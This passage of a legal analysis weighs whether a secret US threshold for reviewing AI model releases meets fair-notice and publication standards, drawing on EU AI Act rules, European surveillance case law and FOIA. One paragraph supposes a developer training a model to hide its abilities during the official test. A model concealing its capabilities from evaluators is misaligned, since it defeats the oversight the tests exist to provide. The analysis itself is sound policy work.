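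The Supreme Court set the Commission's orders aside because neither broadcaster had fair notice. The government relied on a 1960 decision in which the Commission had remarked that televising nudes "might well raise a serious question" under the indecency law. The Court held that this isolated and ambiguous remark could not justify a fine of more than $1 million, especially as the Commission had since described 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief" and let the broadcast pass. The Court also ruled for Fox, which had not been fined, despite the government's argument that the Commission had promised not to hold the broadcasts against the company. The Commission still had the legal power to count them as earlier offences, and its findings could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. A clear public statement of the new policy before the broadcasts would presumably have been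 adequate notice, although the Court did not rule on whether the policy itself was too vague.

The fair notice doctrine would have been little help to Anthropic in June. In its letter, the Commerce Department threatened penalties only for what the company might do after receiving it, and direct contact of this kind counts as notice under *General Electric*. Anthropic's problem was that it could not have foreseen the letter itself. American fair notice concerns punishment, while the European requirement also covers whether people could foresee a restriction. A developer would have a better fair notice claim if the government penalised it for releasing a model without knowing that the model had crossed the secret threshold, but Section 3 of the executive order creates no such penalty.

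### Vague words, wide discretion and hidden content

People may be unable to predict a decision because the rule is vague, as with the French definition of a medicine. The rule may be clear but leave officials wide discretion, which was the human rights court's worry about the Swiss licences in *Autronic*. Or officials may have hidden part of an exact rule.

The American framework combines a vague phrase, "advanced cyber capabilities", with official discretion and an unpublished threshold. In June 2026, Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, thought the phrase was apparently meant to be defined within the classified process. If so, officials may have a quite precise definition that is unavailable to everyone else.

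A secret numerical threshold is not vague in the usual American sense. In *Fox*, the US Supreme Court repeated that a rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact must be proved, not merely because a fact is hard to prove. Officials applying a secret threshold of 60 points know which fact matters, but the developer does not, so for the developer the effect is much the same as that of a vague rule. The vagueness doctrine is also meant to stop officials from acting arbitrarily, and here a secret number has an advantage over a vague public standard, because two models that both score 63 should receive the same treatment, whoever made them. This advantage is real only if someone outside the agency can check that officials used the number.

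A vague public standard is more useful than a hidden number to people who must obey it. A developer can argue that the words do not cover its model, a judge can decide, and the next developer can read the decision. French law on vitamins slowly became clearer this way. Arguing about the words achieves nothing if a hidden number determines the outcome.

European judges would probably disregard secret criteria that the developer cannot see, however precise they are. In *Silver*, the unpublished orders could make the prison rules foreseeable only to the extent that prisoners knew what the orders contained. For a developer that has had no briefing, a court would therefore judge the American design as if the published phrase were the whole rule. Whether the phrase is clear in the large majority of cases, as *Cantoni* requires, then depends on which cases the court counts. Companies and hobbyists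 release thousands of small AI models that plainly have no advanced cyber capabilities, so doubtful cases are rare if the court counts every model. But the order is aimed at a few companies whose models all write and analyse software well, and doubtful cases could be most of what they release. Counting only those companies' models seems better, because the European Court of Human Rights has said that foreseeability depends on the number and status of the people a rule addresses.

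### Training compute and published criteria in the EU

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold that developers can predict much more easily. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps.

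A developer can estimate this figure before training starts. For many language models, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. With 12 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. The Act depends on developers being able to make this calculation, because they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it. They can also argue that their model is an exception and presents no systemic risk.

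The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but not on this point. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows no changes to the compute presumption, the notification procedure or the criteria for designation. The version of *Article 51* consolidated on July 27, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the compute threshold as 10²⁵. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

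The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Only the criterion about market reach has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. It does not say how much weight each criterion has. If a model used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has 12,000 business users, its developer knows that the Commission could designate it and which evidence would matter, but cannot predict whether the Commission will.

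This discretion is wide, but the criteria are published, so the developer is better placed than it would be under a hidden threshold. The developer can address each criterion, and if it has new reasons, it can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As the list grows, other developers can compare their models with those listed.

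The compute threshold is predictable because it measures what goes into a model, but this is also its main weakness. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes compute as a screen, not a definition of risk. Developers can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, more efficient methods can achieve the same capability with less compute, and a small amount of further training can change what a model does without taking it over the threshold. The threshold can also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Their developers could easily foresee this, but that would not help them if their models were not especially dangerous.

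In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to have a way of changing both the number and what it measures. The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and postponed its work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Any change makes long-term planning harder, but the Commission would have to change the EU's threshold through a public legal act, which developers could read. American officials could change a classified threshold between the start of a training run and the model's release, and the developer might never find out.

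### How much a secret threshold adds to the uncertainty

Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warned in June that developers might not know beforehand whether their models met the classified threshold. Some of this uncertainty would remain even if officials published everything, because no developer knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. The following example uses invented numbers to separate the uncertainty caused by secrecy from the rest.

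Suppose officials score models from 0 to 100 on a secret test and designate every model that scores at least 60. A developer uses its own tests to estimate its model's score. The estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the true score is within 8 points of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

If the developer knows the threshold is 60, an estimate of 60 means a 50% chance of designation. Assuming the error in the estimate follows a bell curve, the chance is 10% at 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold and 90% at 1.28 above it. Here 1.28 standard deviations is about 10 points, so the outcome is in doubt for estimates between roughly 50 and 70.

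Suppose the threshold is also secret. The developer's best guess is still 60, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(8² + 12²), or about 14.4 points, and the doubtful zone now runs from about 42 to 78. In a third case, the developer can run the official test on its own model, which removes the 8-point error, but it still has to guess the threshold.

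| What the developer knows | Standard deviation | Span between a 10% and a 90% chance of designation |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold, but not the test | 8 | 2.563 × 8 = about 21 points |
| Neither | √(8² + 12²) = 14.4 | 2.563 × 14.4 = about 37 points |
| The test, but not the threshold | 12 | 2.563 × 12 = about 31 points |

A developer that estimates its score at 50 has about an 11% chance of designation if it knows the threshold and about a 24% chance if it does not. Many companies would sign contracts for a fixed launch date at an 11% risk but hesitate at 24%.

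In this example, publishing the threshold cuts the span from 37 points to 21, whereas giving the developer access to the test cuts it only to 31. Access to the test would help more if the developer were less sure of its own score than of the threshold, so the example doesn't establish which secret matters more in practice. It does illustrate that officials can remove much of the uncertainty without revealing any test tasks.

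However, publishing the threshold helps only if the developer can relate its scale to tests that it can run. The error of 8 points assumes that it can. If the developer has no idea what kind of networks or flaws the official test contains, its error might be 25 points. Publishing the threshold would then narrow the span only from 71 points to 64. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long set public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. But a manufacturer can read the length of a key from its own design, whereas a developer can learn little from a score of 60 on an unseen test until officials also publish something to compare it with, such as sample tasks or the scores of well-known models.

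### Asking officials in advance

A developer might not need to predict the outcome if it could ask in advance, and clause 3(b) of the executive order provides for such questions. An official answer, which Cantoni lacked when he stocked vitamin C, is more reliable than a forecast. *General Electric* also supports the idea that a direct message from an agency can replace public notice.

But Cantoni could have asked before he bought any tablets. Officials can test a model only once it exists, and by then the developer has spent most of the money for the training run, chosen the model's size and training data, and may have promised customers a release date. De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether a review will apply. A developer could submit a half-trained version, but further training might take the finished model over the threshold, so an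 early finding that no review applies would be of little use. After a late answer, the developer can still fit its launch around the review or give the model stronger safeguards, but it can no longer use the answer to decide which model to train.

Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for a response and that developers may learn little about how officials evaluated their models. If officials answer only "no", a developer whose model scored 59 would get the same answer as one whose model scored 20, although the first should expect its next model to be covered and the second probably should not. The order also gives developers no enforceable right to an answer. In *Fox*, the US Supreme Court refused to let a broadcaster's protection depend on an agency's promise to be lenient.

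The developer's customers have even less information for predicting a decision. De Mooy mentions universities, health systems and banks that now depend on frontier models and discovered in June that a government decision could cut off an important supplier without warning. A bank choosing between two models in the spring would want to know which one officials were likely to hold back in the summer. Clause 3(b) lets a developer ask about its models but does not let a bank ask, and the developer may prefer not to tell its customers that it has asked.

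Rival developers learn nothing either if the answers stay confidential. When the French Court of Cassation ruled on one shop's products, every other shop could read the decision, and the human rights court expected Cantoni to take such published decisions into account. Confidential answers leave no public record, so officials could treat two similar models differently without either developer finding out. Companies that submit models often would gradually work out where the threshold lies, while a newcomer in the invented example would still know only that it falls somewhere in the 37-point span.

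## How European courts treat rules whose methods must stay secret

A European government that wanted to keep an AI threshold secret would find its best precedents in cases about surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights relaxes the foreseeability requirement for phone tapping and security vetting, but its judgments since 1984 have gradually settled what states must still publish.

### Phone taps and job vetting

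The trial of James Malone, an English antique dealer accused of handling stolen goods, revealed that the police had listened to one of his telephone calls under a warrant from the Home Secretary. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), the British government argued that the requirements of accessibility and foreseeability are appropriate for laws that regulate people's conduct, but not for surveillance laws, which give people no rules to follow.

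The European Court of Human Rights partly agreed. A suspect has no right to foresee when the authorities are likely to listen "so that he can adapt his conduct accordingly". But officials can more easily abuse a power they use in secret, so the law must give citizens an adequate indication of when, and on what conditions, officials may use it. English law did not do this, because nobody could tell which parts of the official practice were binding and which ministers could change.

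The court applied similar reasoning to job vetting in *Leander v. Sweden* (1987). Torsten Leander, a carpenter, lost a job at a naval museum beside a naval base after the authorities checked him against a secret police register. They never told him what it contained. The court held that he did not need to foresee precisely which checks the police would make. It was enough that a published ordinance explained when the authorities could use the register, and that people outside the police, including members of parliament, supervised the system. In 1997 the Swedish government conceded that it had had no grounds for treating Leander as a security risk, a mistake the supervisors had not caught, and paid him compensation.

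### What a state has to publish

In the 1990s Germany's foreign intelligence service searched international telecommunications for catchwords, without starting from a named suspect. Gabriele Weber, a journalist living in Uruguay, and Cesar Saravia, who took messages for her, complained about this "strategic monitoring". One of their objections, the European Court of Human Rights recorded, was that the catchwords remained secret. The court rejected the complaint in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), and listed what a surveillance law must contain:

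- the kinds of offence that can lead to interception
- the categories of people whose communications the authorities may intercept
- a limit on how long interception may last
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the material
- the precautions for passing it to others
- the circumstances in which officials may or must erase it

A state can meet all of these requirements without revealing its search terms. German law named the dangers that could justify monitoring, such as terrorist attacks and arms trafficking, and each monitoring order had to list its search terms. Two bodies outside the intelligence service supervised the monitoring: a board of nine members of parliament, some of them from the opposition, and a four-person commission whose president had to be qualified as a judge.

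Britain had comparable powers but published much less about them. Liberty and two other civil liberties groups complained that a British facility had intercepted their calls, faxes and emails between 1990 and 1997. A 1985 Act required the minister to make "such arrangements as he considers necessary" to control which intercepted messages officials read. These arrangements were in internal manuals, which the government refused to publish. It argued that people could use them to avoid interception, and that they were too technical for an untrained reader to understand.

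The government did describe the safeguards in outline. An official who wanted to search the material had to send a written justification to a different branch, which ran the search. An independent Commissioner could examine everything, and every senior judge who had held the post was satisfied with what he found.

In *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights still found a breach. The Commissioner's approval was an important safeguard against abuse, but it made the law no clearer to the public, because he could not reveal what the arrangements were. To test the government's claim that publication would be dangerous, the court also looked at what states had published. Germany had put similar rules in a statute, and Britain had since published long extracts from a code of practice under a newer law. A British tribunal, in a ruling the court quoted,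 had considered it unnecessary to publish the precise details of the safeguards. The court did not ask for every detail either, but it wanted some public indication of how officials selected, shared, stored and destroyed what they intercepted.

The published code helped Britain win *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010). Malcolm Kennedy, who had served a prison sentence after a disputed conviction, suspected that the authorities were intercepting his business calls. The court accepted "national security" and "serious crime" as sufficiently clear grounds for interception, since no law can list every threat in advance. It also gave weight to the Commissioner and to a tribunal that would hear anyone's complaint without proof of interception. The comparison with *Liberty* is inexact because a warrant in Kennedy's case had to name one person or one set of premises. But the detailed operating instructions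 stayed secret in both cases, and the public code explains much of the difference in outcome.

*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) concerned documents that look more like a test specification. Russian mobile operators had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. The specifications were annexed to a ministerial order, and officials had never published them in a generally accessible official journal because they considered them technical. The court agreed that the annexes mainly described equipment, but they also required the equipment to keep no record of interceptions. Because this affected every subscriber's privacy, the court held that such a document had to be accessible to the public. It did not find a breach on this point, because a ministry magazine had printed the order and a private online database had copied it. Russia lost on other grounds, including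 that direct access let the security service bypass the judges who were supposed to authorise each tap.

### Signposts to secret rules

The most detailed ruling on how much a government can hide came from Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the country's intelligence services. In 2013, leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting internet communications through programmes called Prism and Upstream. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups asked the tribunal whether the British services could lawfully receive the material. The case is usually called *Liberty v GCHQ*; GCHQ is Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

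The government would neither confirm nor deny most of the allegations, so the tribunal heard five days of public argument on assumed facts. It then read the agencies' internal rules in a closed procedure, in which judges see secret evidence that the affected party does not. The government's barrister called these rules the arrangements "below the waterline".

Mr Justice Burton (2014), the tribunal's president, set two conditions for keeping such rules secret. First, the public must know that the rules exist, and their content must be "sufficiently signposted" to give an adequate indication of it. Second, the rules must be subject to proper oversight. When the case began, the public knew that statutes required the agencies to have "arrangements", and that a parliamentary committee and the Commissioner had found no circumvention of British law. Not even a summary of the rules had been published.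 A senior official testified that the government could not safely publish them in full.

During the case the government agreed to disclose a summary, which it then amended and extended. It covers roughly a page and contains four main points:

- The agencies may ask a foreign government for unanalysed intercepted communications if a British warrant already covers them and the agencies cannot obtain them without foreign help.
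- Without such a warrant they may ask only if the request does not deliberately circumvent British law, for example because interception from Britain is technically impossible. The minister must decide personally.
- Requests without a warrant would be exceptional, and the agencies had never made one.
- Material from abroad is subject to the same internal safeguards as material that the agencies intercept themselves.

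The tribunal held in December 2014 that this was enough. The groups objected that the summary did not identify the documents behind it, so outsiders could not tell what it summarised. The judges answered that they had read the underlying rules and that the summary was accurate. While reading them, they had also found that if the minister approved a request without a warrant, a protection for people known to be in the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man) might not apply. Burton wanted a procedure to close this gap.

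Two months later the tribunal dealt with the period before the disclosures. Burton (2015) restated the December finding that the current regime was lawful, but the tribunal declared that the sharing had been unlawful until the government made the summary public. According to Bernal, in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first time in its fifteen years that the tribunal had upheld a complaint against the intelligence services. Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, called it a hollow victory, and the agencies could carry on much as before. But the government had operated for years without the summary and produced it only when a court was examining the secret rules in detail.

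The European Court of Human Rights reviewed the same British powers in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) and was stricter about one of them, bulk interception. It now requires "end-to-end safeguards" for that power. An independent body must approve the operation at the start, officials must assess at each stage whether their actions are necessary and proportionate, and another independent body must be able to review the operation afterwards. Britain breached the Convention because a minister approved the warrants and the applications for them did not state the categories of search terms analysts would use. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had found that interception regime lawful in 2014.

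A majority of the Strasbourg judges found no breach in the arrangements for sharing with foreign agencies. By then the government had published the substance of its courtroom summary in a code. The court also repeated that states need not reveal every detail of a secret regime if enough information is public. The court's requirement about search terms applied to the application that the approving body reads. Analysts did not have to list every term even there, and they did not have to publish any.

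### Screening people against criteria

Airport screening resembles a capability threshold more than phone tapping does, because officials use a rule to decide whom to examine further. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger data to national authorities, who compare it with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out unknown suspects. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system, and the EU Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) after reading many limits into it.

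The Court of Justice allowed the authorities to keep the criteria from travellers while handling a case. But travellers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The traveller must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

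A person also has to review every match. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six automated matches were wrong. The court ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention, because the criteria must be fixed in advance. Another reason was that nobody might be able to explain to a traveller why such a system had produced a match.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the same court considered a company's secret algorithm. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A complex formula would not have been enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much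 she could see. The court was applying data protection law, which protects individuals, so an AI developer could not rely on the ruling directly.

In live facial recognition, police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that the force's policies on the technology left individual officers too much discretion. Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarise the reasons in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a later case about London. The watchlist could include suspects and people wanted on a warrant, which were clear categories, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. No document set out criteria for where officers could place the cameras.

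The Court of Appeal also found that the Welsh force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer regarded the details needed for that check as commercially confidential. The judges found this understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty to find out.

London's police rewrote their policy in 2024. The new policy allows the cameras in "crime hotspots", at certain security operations, or where police have specific intelligence about a wanted person's location. A hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Officers may use crime data, intelligence or "operational experience" to identify one. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had mistaken for his brother, and Silkie Carlo, a privacy campaigner, argued that the policy still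 left officers free to choose almost any busy place.

The claimants lost in April 2026. Their expert had estimated that the hotspot rules would permit cameras in 85% of the police district, which he later revised to 62%. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, refused to admit his reports. Even a very broad power can be lawful. The question, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), is whether sufficiently clear rules and safeguards constrain the discretion. The judges also found no legal authority entitling the claimants to a breakdown of the operational judgements behind a choice of location.

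On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that it was set to go to appeal. The claimants did not dispute that the police may use the technology or argue that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

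The judgment also gives a threshold value, which the American government has not released for AI models. The software gives each face a similarity score and alerts officers when the score exceeds the threshold, which was 0.6 until June 2024 and has been 0.64 since late July 2024. In laboratory tests at 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the system wrongly matched about one face in 6,000. An earlier court in the *Bridges* litigation had thought the legal framework need not fix such "sensitivity settings", but London's police disclosed theirs even though the people they were looking for included fugitives.

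### Is a developer like a surveillance target?

A government defending a secret AI threshold could build its case from these judgments as follows:

1. If officials published the criteria, people could use them to defeat the measure.
2. The party affected is a target with a reason to evade.
3. Independent oversight protects that party well enough without publication.
4. The state may therefore keep the criteria secret.

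In *Liberty*, the European Court of Human Rights tested the claim that publication would be dangerous by looking at what other states had published. Judges considering a secret AI threshold could make the same comparison with the European Union's compute threshold, which is set out in the statute. A government could fairly reply that training compute is different from measured capability, so a compute threshold can be safe to publish even if a capability threshold is not.

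The London police are a harder comparison for the government because they normally announce facial recognition deployments on their website beforehand, except when a deployment is urgent or involves sensitive intelligence. A wanted person who reads the notice can avoid the cameras. Yet the cameras produced 453 alerts between September 11 and December 31, 2024, none of them false, so the notices clearly did not make the cameras useless. Nobody knows how many more alerts there would have been without the notices.

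The case for secrecy also depends on what people would do with the information. In *Malone*, a suspect who adapted his conduct would stop talking on the telephone, and the police would learn nothing. A developer that learned the threshold might submit its model earlier, tell its partners to expect a delay, or build a weaker model that stays below the threshold. These responses would help officials or at least do them no harm. The harmful response would be to train a model to hide its ability during the test. A dishonest developer that knew the threshold would know how much ability to hide, but it would also need to know something about the test tasks to hide that ability reliably. The government therefore has a much stronger case for keeping the tasks secret than for keeping the threshold secret.

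The developer is harder to treat as a surveillance target. In *Malone*, the court distinguished secret surveillance from laws that "place restrictions on the conduct of individuals", and relaxed the foreseeability requirement only for surveillance. A compulsory review before release restricts conduct. The developer knows that officials are testing its model because it handed the model over, and its lawful plans depend on the outcome. A suspect has no comparable interest in knowing whether the police are listening. Holgate and Farbey relied on a similar distinction in the police's favour, noting that facial recognition does not regulate what a passer-by may do and that the police have no interest in most of the people who walk past the cameras. A model review, by contrast, is directed at one company and may decide when it can sell its product.

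The government's best reply is *Leander*. Like the developer, Leander had applied openly and knew that a check would follow, and the court still allowed the state to keep the details from him. But the vetting only barred him from certain sensitive public posts, and he was otherwise free to live and work as he chose. The court observed that the Convention gives nobody a right to such a post. An AI review, by contrast, covers a private company's own product, intended for a general market. Vetting also looks mainly at an applicant's past, which he could not have changed by reading the criteria, whereas a developer could still use them to decide what to train.

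Developers may cooperate with a test and still try to influence its result. The tobacco companies in the cigarette dispute also submitted to an official test, but their cigarettes had ventilation holes that lowered the readings. A developer that expects to lose months of sales from a designation has a similar incentive. A court could reasonably treat developers as possible evaders when officials want to withhold the test tasks, and as ordinary regulated businesses when officials want to withhold the rule that decides whether they may release a model.

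Independent oversight can replace part of what publication provides. A judge or commissioner who has seen the threshold can check that officials applied the same number to two companies, or that they did not lower it to catch a firm they disliked. But a commissioner who knows that the threshold is 12 networks out of 40 cannot help a developer decide in March what to train for release in September. This hardly matters in surveillance cases, because the law does not protect a suspect's wish to plan around a wiretap. For a developer, losing the ability to plan is a large part of the harm, and oversight cannot restore it.

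Oversight would also have to exist, but under Executive Order 14409 nobody outside the executive has to approve the threshold, and there is no appeal. A European state that copied this arrangement for a surveillance power would have difficulty satisfying *Big Brother Watch*, where the court found that approval by a minister was not independent enough. The public also knows little about the American framework beyond the fact that it exists, that it concerns "advanced cyber capabilities" and that one of its documents has seven pages. This is close to the British position before December 2014, when the public knew of "arrangements" but had no summary of them.

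### What a European state could keep secret

No European court has ruled on a secret AI threshold. The table applies the judgments, layer by layer, to a compulsory review that can delay a model's release.

| Layer of the criterion | Could the state withhold it? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rule's existence and whom it covers | No | *Liberty v GCHQ*: the public must know that the rules exist |
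| 2. The kind of capability measured | Only the finer detail | *Weber and Saravia*: the law named the dangers, but the catchwords stayed secret |
| 3. The threshold value | From the public, possibly; from the developers it binds, probably not | *Malone*: the relaxed standard does not extend to rules that restrict conduct |
| 4. The test tasks and scoring | The tasks, yes; the scoring rules, only in part | *Zakharov*: technical documents must be accessible if they affect people's rights |
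| 5. The result for a given model | From the public, yes; from its developer, no | *Ligue des droits humains*: the person affected must be able to decide whether to sue |

The threshold value is the least certain entry. A state could argue for keeping it secret on the grounds that catchwords are also precise triggers and that the *Bridges* litigation did not require a published sensitivity setting. But a catchword or a facial match only leads an official to look more closely, and Holgate and Farbey explain that British courts expect more precise law for more intrusive measures. If crossing the AI threshold led only to a conversation with officials, the state could probably keep the number secret. If crossing it delayed a release, developers would have a strong claim to know the number, at least in confidence. Under EU law, even confidential disclosure would probably not be enough, because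 after *Heinrich* an unpublished threshold could not impose obligations on developers.

The scoring rules need to be divided into public and secret ones because some of them decide the outcome. In the invented test, a partial break-in counts for nothing. If the agency began to count it as half a success, a model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable. Like the Russian requirement that equipment keep no log, such a rule looks technical but decides something that matters to the people affected. A developer can understand the rule without the agency publishing the addresses of the simulated networks or the flaws planted in them.

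To withhold the tasks, the state would need most of the safeguards that the surveillance cases demand. An independent body with technical staff would have to approve the test and the threshold before officials used them, as well as each later change. The agency would have to keep records that let this body compare how different models were treated. If a developer challenged its designation, a court would need access to everything, including the tasks. The state would also have to publish an outline of the method, and the independent body would have to confirm that it matched the secret documents, as the British tribunal did.

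The outline could be short. For the invented test, it might state that the agency gives a model 24 hours on each of 40 simulated company networks, provides standard tools, forbids human help and counts only complete takeovers. These details reveal none of the planted flaws, but a developer could use them to build a rough copy of the test.

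## Publication duties in United States law and the voluntary framework

The United States also restricts the use of unpublished rules, but by statute. Protect Democracy is requesting the AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's first two paragraphs, 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1) and (a)(2), also require agencies to publish certain material without a request, and limit how agencies can use that material if they don't publish it.

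### What agencies must publish

Paragraph (a)(1) concerns the Federal Register, the government's daily official journal. Each agency must print there:

- where and how the public can obtain information, make requests and get decisions
- how the agency generally does its work, including the "formal and informal procedures available"
- its rules of procedure and its instructions for papers, reports and examinations
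- its substantive rules of general applicability, and its general policies and interpretations
- any change to these

If an agency fails to publish something on this list, nobody may "be required to resort to, or be adversely affected by" it unless they have "actual and timely notice" of its terms. An agency can publish a reference to a document instead of its full text, as the EU did with the cigarette standards, if the people affected can reasonably obtain the document and the Director of the Federal Register approves.

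Paragraph (a)(2) requires an agency to make some material available online that it need not print in the Register. This includes final decisions in individual cases, policy statements, and staff manuals and instructions "that affect a member of the public". An agency may rely on this material against a private party only if the agency has indexed and released it, or if the party had actual and timely notice.

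In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Bureau of Indian Affairs could not use an unpublished limit on welfare payments to turn Ramon Ruiz away. Ruiz, a member of the Papago tribe, lived in Ajo, Arizona, about 15 miles from his tribe's reservation. When a strike at the copper mine stopped his wages in 1967, he applied to the Bureau for general assistance. The Bureau refused because its internal manual limited the payments to people living on reservations. The Court relied on both the Act and the Bureau's own rules about publication. Ruiz faced no penalty, so the fair notice doctrine would not have helped him.

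### Briefed and unbriefed developers

If an agency used the hypothetical threshold of 12 networks out of 40 to delay releases, and no exemption from publication applied, it would have to publish the threshold in the Federal Register. The threshold is general because it applies to every model, even though only a few companies' models come near it. The agency would also have to publish how developers can ask for an advance determination, because that is an informal procedure available to them.

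If officials told one developer the threshold in January, and the developer then trained a model for release in September, it had actual and timely notice. The agency could apply the threshold to that model without publishing anything. It could probably do the same under European human rights law, but it could not under EU law.

However, the notice has to cover the terms of the rule. If a briefing explained how to submit a model but left out the threshold, the agency could enforce only the submission procedure against the developer. A briefing in August would arguably also come too late for a model the developer finished training in July.

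A start-up that has not heard about an unpublished threshold can insist that it not be applied against the company. Some appeals courts also require the start-up to prove that publication would have changed what it did, for example by leading it to train a smaller model or promise customers a later date. Officials could therefore enforce the rule against one company and not against its competitor on the same day. They could also end the start-up's protection for future models by telling it the threshold in a letter.

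Under paragraph (a)(2), the agency has to release its decisions about particular models, apart from any exempt passages, if they count as final orders in individual cases. It could not cite its decision about a rival's model against a developer that had never seen that decision. Paragraph (a)(2) probably also covers instructions telling NSA staff how to score a partial break-in, because they affect which models cross the threshold.

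Courts disagree about how far they can enforce these duties. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Kennecott Utah Copper v. Department of the Interior* (1996) that the Act lets judges order an agency to give records to the person who sued, but not to print them in the Federal Register. Federal appeals courts in California and New York have since allowed orders to post paragraph (a)(2) material online. In the Washington court, a developer would benefit more from the bar on adverse effects than from suing for publication, and could raise that bar if officials used the unpublished threshold against it.

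### An unpublished airport rule

The nearest American case arose on July 4, 2002, when John Gilmore, a software entrepreneur and civil liberties campaigner, tried to fly to the Washington area without showing identification. Airline staff in Oakland would not let him board. In San Francisco, another airline offered to let him fly if he accepted a more thorough search, but he refused. The identification requirement came from a directive that the Transportation Security Administration had sent to the airlines. The agency had not classified the directive, but a statute let it withhold "sensitive security information", and the government would not at first confirm that the directive existed.

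In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a federal appeals court in California read the directive in private and ruled for the government. The court treated the directive as a final order it could review because airlines had to obey it. It considered notice under the Constitution's due process clause, not under section 552. It held that Gilmore had adequate notice because airline staff had told him about the policy and how to comply with it. The policy also carried no criminal penalties.

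Gilmore never saw the text, but he knew what he had to do to board the plane. A developer that learns only that its model is "covered" knows less. It can submit to the review, as Gilmore could have submitted to the search, but it cannot tell how to keep its next model below the threshold. The ruling would therefore help a government that withheld the framework document but told developers the threshold, and would help much less if officials withheld both. Gottfried Heinrich, the passenger with the tennis racquet, fared better before the EU court in Luxembourg because the EU has a stricter publication rule.

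Congress had also given the transportation agency specific power to withhold security information from the public. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government has not identified any statute that supports the AI review framework.

### Export controls and the missing section

Section 552 is part of the Administrative Procedure Act, which also requires agencies to invite public comment on most new rules and lets people challenge final decisions in court. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Act. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, the Commerce Department's export control functions are not subject to "sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706" of title 5. Section 553 requires agencies to invite comments, the sections after it mainly cover hearings, and sections 701 to 706 provide the ordinary right to judicial review.

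That list does not include section 552, so the publication duties still apply to export controls, but they have little effect on an "is informed" letter. The export regulations let the department impose a licence requirement by telling a person individually or by amending the regulations in the Federal Register. A letter about one company's named models is not a rule of general applicability, and its recipient has actual notice. Anthropic had actual notice on June 12, though only ninety minutes to comply.

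The department must still have had some way of deciding which models should get a letter. If it wrote down a general policy or gave its staff instructions, it would need an exemption to withhold them. If it only made a decision about Anthropic's models when the Amazon report arrived, it had nothing to publish, because section 552 does not require officials to have criteria. Members of Congress asked in June for the standards behind the letter, but there may have been no document setting them out.

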